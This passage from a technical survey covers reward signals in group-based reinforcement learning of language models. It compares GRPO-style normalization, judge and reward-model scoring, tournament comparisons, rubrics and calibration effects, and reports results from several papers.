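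This interpretation also makes sense of some rules of thumb that violate the ordinary theory, such as discarding some of the wrong answers or giving extra weight to high-scoring ones. In a larger test with a 7-billion-parameter model, giving high-scoring answers extra weight earned more reward than GRPO at a similar distance from the initial model. The analysis doesn't prove that any of these methods converges. All the stale answers in the experiments came from earlier versions of the same model, and answers written by people or by a different model could differ much more from what the trained model would say.

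## Scoring answers separately or against each other

Clipping rules and probability ratios leave the scores unchanged. If a scorer gives every answer in a group nearly the same score, or scores that are mostly noise, the model can't learn which answers were better, however the update is refined.

### Two levels or many

A verifier only marks each answer right or wrong, so the model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers will be all right or all wrong with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes. For eight answers, that probability is under 1% when $p$ is 0.5, but 43% when it is 0.9 and 66% when it is 0.05. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) instead measures the share of prompts whose answers get at least two different rewards.

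Reward models and judge models give graded scores, so they can rank two correct solutions, or two travel plans, for which there is no single correct answer. However, their scores are less reliable than a verifier's.

Extra scoring levels can do harm even when the scores are accurate. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found that partial credit can hurt policy-gradient training when a model starts out much more likely to be partly right than fully right. In the simplest version of their mathematical model, each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, which grows at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. Suppose a language model gives a wrong answer 49% of the time, a half-right answer 50% of the time and a fully right one 1% of the time, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.26, so the half-right answer's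 logit grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 and the right answer's at 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074. Probability shifts to the half-right answer and can stay there for a very long time. If the half-right answer got a reward of 0, only the right answer's logit would grow.

### Good on average, weak within a group

People usually check a judge by correlating its scores with reference ratings over many prompts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) explains how this can mislead. Some prompts are easy for almost any model and others are hard, and a judge can reach a respectable correlation by tracking that difference alone. Tracking it doesn't help group training, because subtracting the group's mean score removes whatever the scores for a prompt have in common.

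Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The scores' correlation with reference ratings was 0.47 over all answers, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values on a scale from 0 to 100, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Picking the top-scored answer achieved 21% of the gain over random choice that always picking the best answer would have achieved.

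A smaller comparison on 500 prompts covered five judges:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

A better judge helps a great deal, but judging may be harder in GRPO than in this test. The candidates here came from models of different sizes and with different instructions, while a GRPO group comes from a single model. In a pilot with several samples from one model, the judge's picks captured only 2.2% of the possible gain, although the overall correlation was 0.70. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the exact figure is unreliable.

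Reward models have the same weakness, partly because preference training leaves the zero point of the scale arbitrary for each prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) estimated that differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in scores from six open reward models, but about 0% of the variation in human ratings on the same prompts. They also found that two recent judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, gave equal scores to 27% to 36% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, even when ten ratings per answer were averaged.

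### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A scorer can rank every pair correctly and still be a poor teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the answers that the current model gives to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled answers:

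$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on the distances between them.

The policy gradient averages $(r-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi$. If all the likely answers score nearly the same, their terms in this average are close to zero, whatever the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues proved that the higher derivatives vanish too, which rules out a slow start followed by rapid gains. Their lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows as the variance of the scores to the power $-1/3$, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times longer. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the score that training maximises.

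They also proved, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. In the proof, the accurate model gives almost equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write, while the inaccurate one scores a single good answer far above the rest. Because reward variance depends on the policy, a reward model that works well for training one language model may give almost equal scores to another's answers.

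To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with the leave-one-out method. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for true human preferences. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's judgements, varying how many of the training pairs came from Pythia's own answers. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order.

| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's own answers |
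|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on a public dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed scorer raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate scorers did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. The gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from a handful of scorers, one of them built to be accurate but have low reward variance, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general.

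The scorer's accuracy matters more as training goes on. With an imperfect scorer, true quality levelled off sooner and could then fall as the policy exploited the scorer's errors. In a second experiment with public reward models, training against the highest-variance model raised that model's scores the most, but the model was inaccurate, so true quality did not rise by a matching amount.

The theory concerns the plain expected reward. When scores are close together, GRPO's division by their standard deviation restores the size of the update, but it also amplifies the noise in the scores.

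### Comparing answers directly

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *ArenaRL* that as a model improves during training on open-ended tasks such as travel planning, its answers grow more alike, and a judge that scores them one at a time puts them all in a narrow band such as 0.8 to 0.9. When the researchers had a judge score the same answers repeatedly, its scores for a single answer varied about as much as the scores of different answers in the group. They therefore have the judge compare two answers side by side, and run each comparison in both orders because judges tend to favour the answer in a particular position.

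A judge that compares answers directly can distinguish some that it would score equally. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs both ways. With direct comparison, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the judge's choices captured 61.2% of the possible gain, up from 21.1%. When the separate scores tied but the reference ratings differed, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so the judge could often tell apart answers it had scored the same. However, about 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately bad answer, which inflates the overall results. In a stricter test with four answers per prompt, comparing all pairs did worse than separate scoring for GPT-4.1-mini and, in a smaller trial, for GPT-5.

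There are several ways to turn comparisons into rewards for a group:

- **All pairs.** Each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Eight answers need 28 comparisons and sixteen need 120.
- **An anchor.** Zhang and colleagues generate one answer by always taking the likeliest token, and compare every other answer with it. Eight answers need seven comparisons, but the method separates poorly between two answers that both beat the anchor.
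- **One ranking of the whole group.** This takes a single call, but the judge's prompt has to hold every answer at once.
- **A knockout tournament.** The winner of each comparison advances. Eight answers again need seven comparisons, but two strong answers may meet early.

Zhang and colleagues seed the tournament by comparing answers with an anchor, then pair the highest seed with the lowest so that strong answers don't meet early. They report that the resulting advantages are nearly as accurate as those from comparing all pairs, while the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the size of the group.

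### Tournament-GRPO

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, replace seeding with repetition. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to research open-ended questions on the web and write long answers. The judge was the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Before training, GPT-4o wrote a rubric of five to seven criteria for each question. In the simplest version, the eight answers to a question get their rewards as follows:

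1. Give every answer zero points.
2. Shuffle the answers and split them into pairs.
3. Show the judge the question, the rubric and one pair at a time, and have it pick a winner.
4. Give each winner a point and drop the losers from this tournament.
5. Shuffle and pair the winners again until one answer remains. This takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 calls.
6. Run the whole tournament $M$ times, adding up the points.
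7. Rescale the totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and add 1 to any answer in the required format.
8. Pass the results to GRPO as ordinary rewards.

A single tournament among eight answers gives the winner 3 points, the other finalist 2, the losing semi-finalists 1 each and the other four 0. If all eight answers have the right format, GRPO turns these scores into advantages of about +2.02, +1.07, +0.12 and −0.83. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best answer has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and getting −0.83. Repeating the tournament with new draws evens out this bad luck.

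After one epoch of training, the models scored as follows on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of long research tasks:

| Reward | Judge calls per question | Training time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores (average of five methods) | 8 | 11.48 h | 38.98 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.59 h | 46.25 |
| One tournament | 7 | 59.65 h | 42.40 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.91 h | 51.01 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.77 h | 52.28 |
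| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.05 h | 46.33 |

Three tournaments scored 6.03 points higher than all-pairs comparison, with a quarter fewer calls and in 21 fewer hours. The reduction in calls can't explain most of the time difference, because four tournaments used as many calls as all-pairs comparison and still finished more than 15 hours sooner.

The scores are also hard to explain by ranking quality. Four tournaments should rank answers at least as well as three, yet the score with four was six points lower. Each row with a tournament comes from a single training run, and the order changed with further training. After the second epoch, the score had fallen to 47.81 with three tournaments, and risen to 50.57 with all pairs and 55.04 with four tournaments. GDPO, which scores answers separately, had reached 50.71.

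Yang and colleagues got firmer evidence by having Qwen3-30B, a model that played no part in training, rate the models from the first epoch. The four tournament versions scored between 38.6 and 43.1, all pairs scored 35.5, and the best method with separate scores got 33.5. The differences were small on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, where tournaments scored 51.1 to 52.5, all pairs 51.7 and the best separate scoring 50.6. The case for comparing answers instead of scoring them separately is therefore fairly good, at least early in training. The case for tournaments over all pairs is weaker, and the best number of tournaments is unclear.

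### What relative scores leave out

A tournament always has a winner, so even if all eight reports are poor, the least poor one gets an advantage of +2.02, the same as the winner of an excellent group. A verifier would give all eight a zero, and the model would not be updated. Rewarding the least poor report can be useful because it may move the model toward better answers. But if the eight are equally good, the winner is arbitrary and the update is just as strong. With tournament scoring, the average reward also doesn't show whether the model is improving, so Yang and colleagues tracked its progress with outside benchmarks.

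Comparisons do not always produce a consistent ranking either. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's preferences may be inconsistent, and they can be so by forming a cycle. Suppose the judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and picks all three over D. Under all-pairs scoring, A, B and C each win two of their three comparisons and get the same reward. In a knockout, whichever of them meets D in the first round wins the tournament. The reward therefore depends on the draw, and the three get roughly equal scores only if the tournament is repeated.

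Relative scores also can't be compared across prompts. This doesn't matter for an update that subtracts the group's mean, but it does for other uses of the scores, such as picking the best 30% of a large pool of answers as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched reward models with and without each prompt's average human rating as a target. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained without that target ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs correct, against 75.3%), but the answers it selected from the pool had an average rating 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

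They also adjusted the scores from six existing reward models by subtracting each prompt's average, computed on a separate set of answers, much as a group baseline does. This changed no ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

### Rubrics as an anchor

A rubric lists specific criteria for quality, such as whether a report names its sources. If a judge scores each answer against the criteria separately, the scores have a fixed reference point, so eight reports that fail every criterion all get the same low score. Tournament-GRPO uses its rubrics only to guide the choice of a winner, so it lacks this reference point.

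In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Meta tested rubric scores in training models to decide whether online content breaks a policy. When they used GRPO with a reward for the correct label alone, the models soon stopped improving. The models' explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some were practically empty. The researchers then added rewards for format, length and the quality of the reasoning. To score the reasoning, a judge answered questions such as whether the explanation had compared two profile pictures correctly.

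Adding the rubric to the other rewards raised the F1 score from 0.49 to 0.61 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.54 to 0.60 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. During training, the reward for correct labels levelled off early, while the rubric score kept rising for most of the run because the rubric still separated answers that the label check scored the same.

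Rubrics don't guarantee that answers will get different scores, though. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, GRPO with a separate score for each criterion reached 42.79 after the first epoch and 41.20 after the second, below all-pairs comparison both times. They point out that a model may learn the easy criteria first, and then all its answers score alike on them.

### Reward models trained on best-of-n picks

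A better reward model is another way to separate answers, and best-of-n sampling is a common source of its training data. Someone draws $N$ answers to a prompt, has a person or a judge pick the best, and pairs it with a random one of the others or with the worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a reward model learns from such pairs. If the rejected answer is an independent draw from the same source, the learned reward is

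$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{P_{\text{best}}(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

Here $P_{\text{base}}$ is the probability of drawing the answer in a single sample, $P_{\text{best}}$ is the probability that it is the best of $N$ samples, and $c(x)$ is the arbitrary constant for each prompt. This reward ranks answers in the true order. In practice the rejected answer comes from the same $N$ candidates, so the formula isn't exact, but the learned reward approaches it as $N$ grows.

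The formula implies that the gap between two answers depends on their rank among the answers the source tends to give. Let $F(y)$ be the share of those answers that are no better than $y$. Each additional candidate widens the gap between $y$ and $y'$ by about $\log\big(F(y)/F(y')\big)$. For answers at the 90th and 45th percentiles, that is 0.69 per candidate. The gap grows slowly if few answers fall between the two, even if one is much better than the other.

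Wider gaps are easier to learn from a few examples. But as $N$ grows, nearly every pair contains one of the very best answers, so few pairs compare middling ones. In a synthetic test, large $N$ gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs, but with 131,072 pairs, $N=2$ was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than $N=8$. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B to real prompts, 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$. The larger $N$ needed a quarter as many labelled pairs but twice as many generated answers. In this test, small $N$ eventually matched the accuracy of large $N$ but never exceeded it. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small one when a judge can supply them easily.

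Changing the mix of candidates can widen particular gaps. On a safety dataset, accuracy rose when Pukdee and colleagues sampled more low-scoring answers and fell when they sampled more high-scoring ones. They attribute this to the mediocre answers that lie between harmful and acceptable ones. All these results concern ranking accuracy. The researchers did not train a policy on the resulting reward models, so we don't yet know whether the wider gaps would also speed up training, as the work on reward variance suggests they might.

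## What dividing by the group's spread does

GRPO largely ignores how far apart the scores in a group are. Because it divides by the group's standard deviation, four near-ties get the same advantages as four answers that range from useless to excellent:

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.00, 7.01, 7.02, 7.03 | 7.015 | 0.011 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 | 2.236 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

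The method keeps the relative spacing of the scores and discards the size of the differences. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 7 give −0.58 three times and +1.73, and so do scores of 7.00, 7.00, 7.00 and 7.01.

Dividing by the spread keeps the advantages on the same scale when a project replaces a reward model whose scores run from 0 to 1 with one whose scores run from −20 to 20. It also keeps training from slowing when a scorer shrinks the gaps between all its scores by the same factor. Squeezed scores did slow training in the experiments by Razin and colleagues. But the size of a gap is often a clue to whether the gap is real. A difference of 0.01 between two reward-model scores may come from an accident of wording, and in the table it counts for as much as a difference of 2.

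### The objective behind right-or-wrong scores

With right-or-wrong scores, we can work out exactly what the division makes training aim for. Let $p$ be the model's chance of answering a prompt correctly. Without the division, the average update points along $\nabla p$, so training raises the success rate itself. With it, the average update in a large group is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

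because the standard deviation of the scores is then close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. By the chain rule, this is the gradient of any function of $p$ whose derivative is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. One such function is $2\arcsin\sqrt p$:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt p \;=\; 2\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p}}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt p} \;=\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Dividing $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ by $\pi$ gives the objective $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt p$, which runs from 0 to 1. Davis and Recht (2025) derived this result and an exact formula for groups of any size in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* The weights below measure how much a small gain in $p$ counts at each success rate. Without dividing by the group's spread, the weight is the same at every success rate.

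| Success rate $p$ | Value of $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt p$ | Weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, large groups | Weight in groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.064 | 10.05 | 2.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.205 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 2.00 | 1.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.795 | 3.33 | 2.33 |

In large groups, a gain on a question that the model solves 1% of the time counts five times as much as a gain on one it solves half the time. In groups of eight, it counts only 1.4 times as much. Fewer than 8% of groups of eight contain a correct answer to the 1% question, and the weight on a gain can never exceed 2.65, which is the advantage a lone correct answer receives.

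The two objectives can rank models differently. Suppose training could produce either a model that solves each of two hard questions 10% of the time, or one that solves the first 1% of the time and the second 20%. The second model has the higher total success rate, 0.21 to 0.20, but the first scores higher on the arcsine objective, 0.41 to 0.36. For two easy questions, success rates of 90% on both give a higher total than 99% and 80%, but 99% and 80% score higher on the arcsine objective, 1.64 to 1.59. So the division spreads effort over hard questions and also rewards perfecting questions that the model has nearly mastered.

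An objective can give extra weight to hard prompts without doing the same for easy ones. Sampling many answers per prompt and training only on the correct ones, with the same total weight for each prompt that has any, comes close to maximising $\log p$, where $p$ is the prompt's success rate, as Davis and Recht also show. Maximising $\log p$ multiplies the gradient of $p$ by $1/p$, which is 100 at a success rate of 0.01 and only 1.1 at 0.9.

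Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain success rate. For a model flexible enough to master every question, all these objectives have the same optimum, which is a correct answer every time. The choice of objective affects the path of training and, if the model can't master every question, which ones it answers less reliably.

### The identity linking GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO

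A large weight on gains in $p$ doesn't mean a large update, since $p$ itself barely responds to training when it is near 0 or 1. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, from July 2026, gives the size of the update for a single group. Let $\mu$ be the share of correct answers, so that the standard deviation $\sigma$ satisfies $\sigma^2=\mu(1-\mu)$. Each correct answer has the advantage $(1-\mu)/\sigma$, and correct answers make up a share $\mu$ of the group. Together they contribute $\mu(1-\mu)/\sigma=\sigma$ times their average gradient. The wrong answers contribute $-\sigma$ times theirs, and the whole step is

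$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct and the wrong answers. This is the same contrast between right and wrong answers that appears in the simplified GRPO objective, now written as an update.

The three methods treat $\sigma$ differently:

- **GRPO** divides the advantages by $\sigma$, and the step has length $\sigma$ times the contrast.
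- **Dr. GRPO** leaves the division out, so the length is $\sigma^2$ times the contrast.
- **DAPO** keeps GRPO's division but replaces the groups where $\sigma$ is zero with new ones.

For a group with one correct answer in eight, $\sigma$ is 0.33 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.11. For an evenly split group, they are 0.5 and 0.25. The first group's multiplier is therefore 66% of the even group's with the division (the ratio of the $\sigma$ values) and 44% without it (the ratio of the $\sigma^2$ values). Evenly split groups have the largest multiplier either way, and the division only makes the difference smaller.

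The identity holds for right-or-wrong scores and for the first update on fresh answers. It leaves out the other changes that Dr. GRPO and DAPO make, such as how they weight tokens in long answers.

The same paper estimates how much the division matters on realistic questions using Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. If groups were very large, problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% would receive 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%. The difficulty bias that Dr. GRPO was designed to remove is thus fairly mild at common group sizes.

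The simulation gave each of 6,000 prompts a single adjustable number instead of using a language model. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest averaged a success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Part of this difference may come simply from longer steps. Since $\sigma$ is never above 0.5, it is always at least twice $\sigma^2$, so the division lengthens the steps for every prompt, and a higher learning rate could make up some of the gap. Unlike the simulation, a language model shares its parameters between prompts, so training on one can help or hurt performance on another.

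### Small gaps and noisy scorers

A reward model's scores can be very noisy, unlike a verifier's scores for mathematics. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each score as $r_i=f_i+\varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is the answer's true quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the scores for a prompt is then about $\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2$. Dividing by the group's spread rescales this variance to 1 for every prompt, however much of it is noise.

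Suppose the reward noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 0.05 on another. Without the division, the noise in the advantages has a standard deviation of 0.1 on both prompts. Dividing by the group's spread leaves it at about 0.10 on the first prompt but raises it to 0.89 on the second, where the answers hardly differ in quality.

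The division magnifies the real differences on that prompt by the same factor of nine, so it doesn't make the ranking of those answers worse. It does harm because a batch contains many prompts, and prompts whose scores are mostly noise now have as much influence as prompts whose scores are informative.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a study of agents that act over several turns, prove a lower bound on the resulting error. If $V$ is the total variance of the scores for a prompt, $K$ is the number of sampled answers and $s$ is the gradient of an answer's log-probability, then the expected squared error of the estimated gradient is at least

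$$\frac1K\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{V}\cdot\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s\rVert^2$$

With a fixed amount of noise, the bound rises as the variance of the scores falls. The rise is limited because $V$ includes the noise, so $\tau^2/V$ never exceeds 1. In the example, this ratio is 0.01 for the prompt with large differences and 0.80 for the other. The proof divides by the prompt's true standard deviation, but GRPO estimates it from the group.

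Li and colleagues tested the effect of the division by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without it on 10,000 chat prompts, with eight answers per prompt and a reward model as the scorer. They made this comparison using the reward model's score alone, then using two versions that multiply the score by a measure of how much an answer differs from the rest of its group.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, with → without division | Arena-Hard creative-writing win rate | Distinct answers per prompt |
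|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% → 52.6% | 61.1% → 68.1% | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × unusual word sequences | 48.5% → 53.8% | 65.3% → 71.9% | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × unusual meaning | 51.6% → 55.2% | 69.7% → 68.8% | 3.35 → 5.49 |

The win rates are based on GPT-4o's judgments. Removing the division improved eight of the nine results, and the one decline is well within the margin of error of about three points. On competition mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference. The noise explanation predicts this contrast, but win rates don't measure how much of the variation in the reward model's scores was noise.

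If near-ties teach so little, a project could also skip them. Wang and colleagues tested this on Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. Success peaked at 44% when updates used the half of the prompts with the most varied rewards, and at 29% when they used the half with the least varied.

### Forecasts of chance events

Dividing by the spread can also do harm when the scores are free of error, if the outcome the model has to predict depends on chance. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability.

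All the answers in a group are forecasts of the same event, so a single outcome determines all their scores. Suppose the event has a true probability of 70% and the group consists of two forecasts, one of 70% and one of 90%:

| Outcome | Probability | Score of 70% forecast | Score of 90% forecast | Advantage of 90% forecast, no division | Advantage of 90% forecast, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
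| Event happens | 0.7 | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.3 | −1.20 | −2.30 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.61 | −0.76 | −0.08 | +0.40 |

Without the division, the overconfident forecast loses on average, as it should, because its losses are much bigger than its wins, though less frequent. The division makes every win and every loss count the same, so the overconfident forecast gains on average. Larger groups have a milder version of the same problem. Once a model's forecasts are mostly above 50%, their scores differ more when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than it shrinks the reward. This pushes the forecasts even higher, which makes the imbalance worse.

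Bereket and Leskovec first trained a tiny model on 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. When they divided by the group's spread, the model learned to give the lowest available forecast, 1%, for every category with a true probability below 50%, and the highest, 99%, for every category above 50%. They then used results from a real biology experiment to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing one gene with the gene-editing tool CRISPR would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in a cell.

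| Method | Calibration error, simulated / CRISPR | AUROC, simulated / CRISPR | Accuracy, simulated / CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 / 0.292 | 0.75 / 0.69 | 0.75 / 0.67 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 / 0.036 | 0.82 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.68 |
| Leave-one-out baseline | 0.002 / 0.040 | 0.82 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 / 0.038 | 0.82 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.67 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and how often the event happened. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% the forecast fell, so it hardly changed. In the simulated task, changing how tightly the update was clipped made no difference, which leaves dividing by the group's spread as the cause.

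The same problem takes a more general form with more than two outcomes. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, show that in large groups the division makes the model aim for altered probabilities. If outcome $k$ has true probability $q(k)$, and the group's scores would have standard deviation $\sigma_k$ if it occurred, the update pulls the forecast toward

$$\tilde q(k)\;\propto\;\frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}$$

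where $\epsilon$ is the small constant in GRPO's denominator. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and their scores have standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The target becomes about 71%, 21% and 7%. With other standard deviations, the target could be flatter than the truth, or could favour a different outcome. The result assumes that the evidence behind the forecast stays fixed, and it describes a single update, so it doesn't guarantee that a fully trained agent will be miscalibrated.

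Ye and colleagues tested it on an agent that searches news articles published before a given date and forecasts events such as policy decisions. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. Their main version, which omits the division, raised top-choice accuracy on later events from 41.6% to 50.5% and lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. The Brier score sums the squared errors of the probabilities over the possible outcomes, so lower is better.

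They then compared training with and without the division, once with the Brier score as the reward and once with the logarithmic score. With either reward, the division made both scores progressively worse. The accuracy of the top choice stayed about the same, with no significant difference at the end.

A standard decomposition of the Brier score explains how this is possible:

$$\text{Brier}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

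*Reliability* measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so lower is better despite the name. *Resolution* measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and higher is better. *Uncertainty* depends only on the events.

Suppose half of a set of yes-or-no events happen 80% of the time and the other half happen 20% of the time. The table scores three ways of forecasting them, using the squared error of the probability of "yes":

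| Forecasts for the two halves | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.036 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.196 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Forecasts of 99% and 1% separate the events as well as 80% and 20% do, and their top choices are right equally often, but they are less reliable. Ye and colleagues found mainly this kind of damage. The division made the model's probabilities too extreme without making it much worse at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulated task, the forecasts became so extreme that they also separated events less well. Once a 60% category and a 95% category both get a forecast of 99%, the forecasts no longer distinguish them, which is why AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.75.

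These experiments reward the stated probability directly. Rewarding only a right or wrong final answer raises different questions about a model's confidence.

### Several rewards at once

Leaving out the division can cause serious problems when a project adds different rewards together. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 1 if the output had the required structure and 0 otherwise. They sampled four answers per question, trained each version five times, and tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

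| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Without the division, the model was about as accurate as with GRPO but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but the different ranges of the two rewards may be a more specific reason. A difference in format is worth at most 1 point, while a difference in correctness can be worth 6. When four answers are equally correct and differ only in format, the division makes that small difference count as much as a difference in correctness would. Without it, those groups have little influence on training compared with groups whose answers differ in correctness.

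GRPO's division has a drawback of its own here, since it works on the total. Take two answers and two right-or-wrong rewards. If one answer earns both rewards and the other earns neither, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. It gives the same advantages if the better answer earns only one reward. GDPO, which stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, scales each reward separately before adding:

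$$A_i=\sum_{k}\frac{r_{k,i}-\bar r_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is answer $i$'s score on reward $k$, and $\bar r_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the group's mean and standard deviation for that reward. An answer that wins on both rewards now gets +2, and one that wins on a single reward gets +1. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

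Separate scaling also removes the difference in range between correctness and format. But with two equally weighted rewards, it can't produce a training signal from a group whose answers all have the same total, although Liu and colleagues suggest that it can. When the total is fixed, one reward must fall by exactly as much as the other rises, so the two scaled values cancel.

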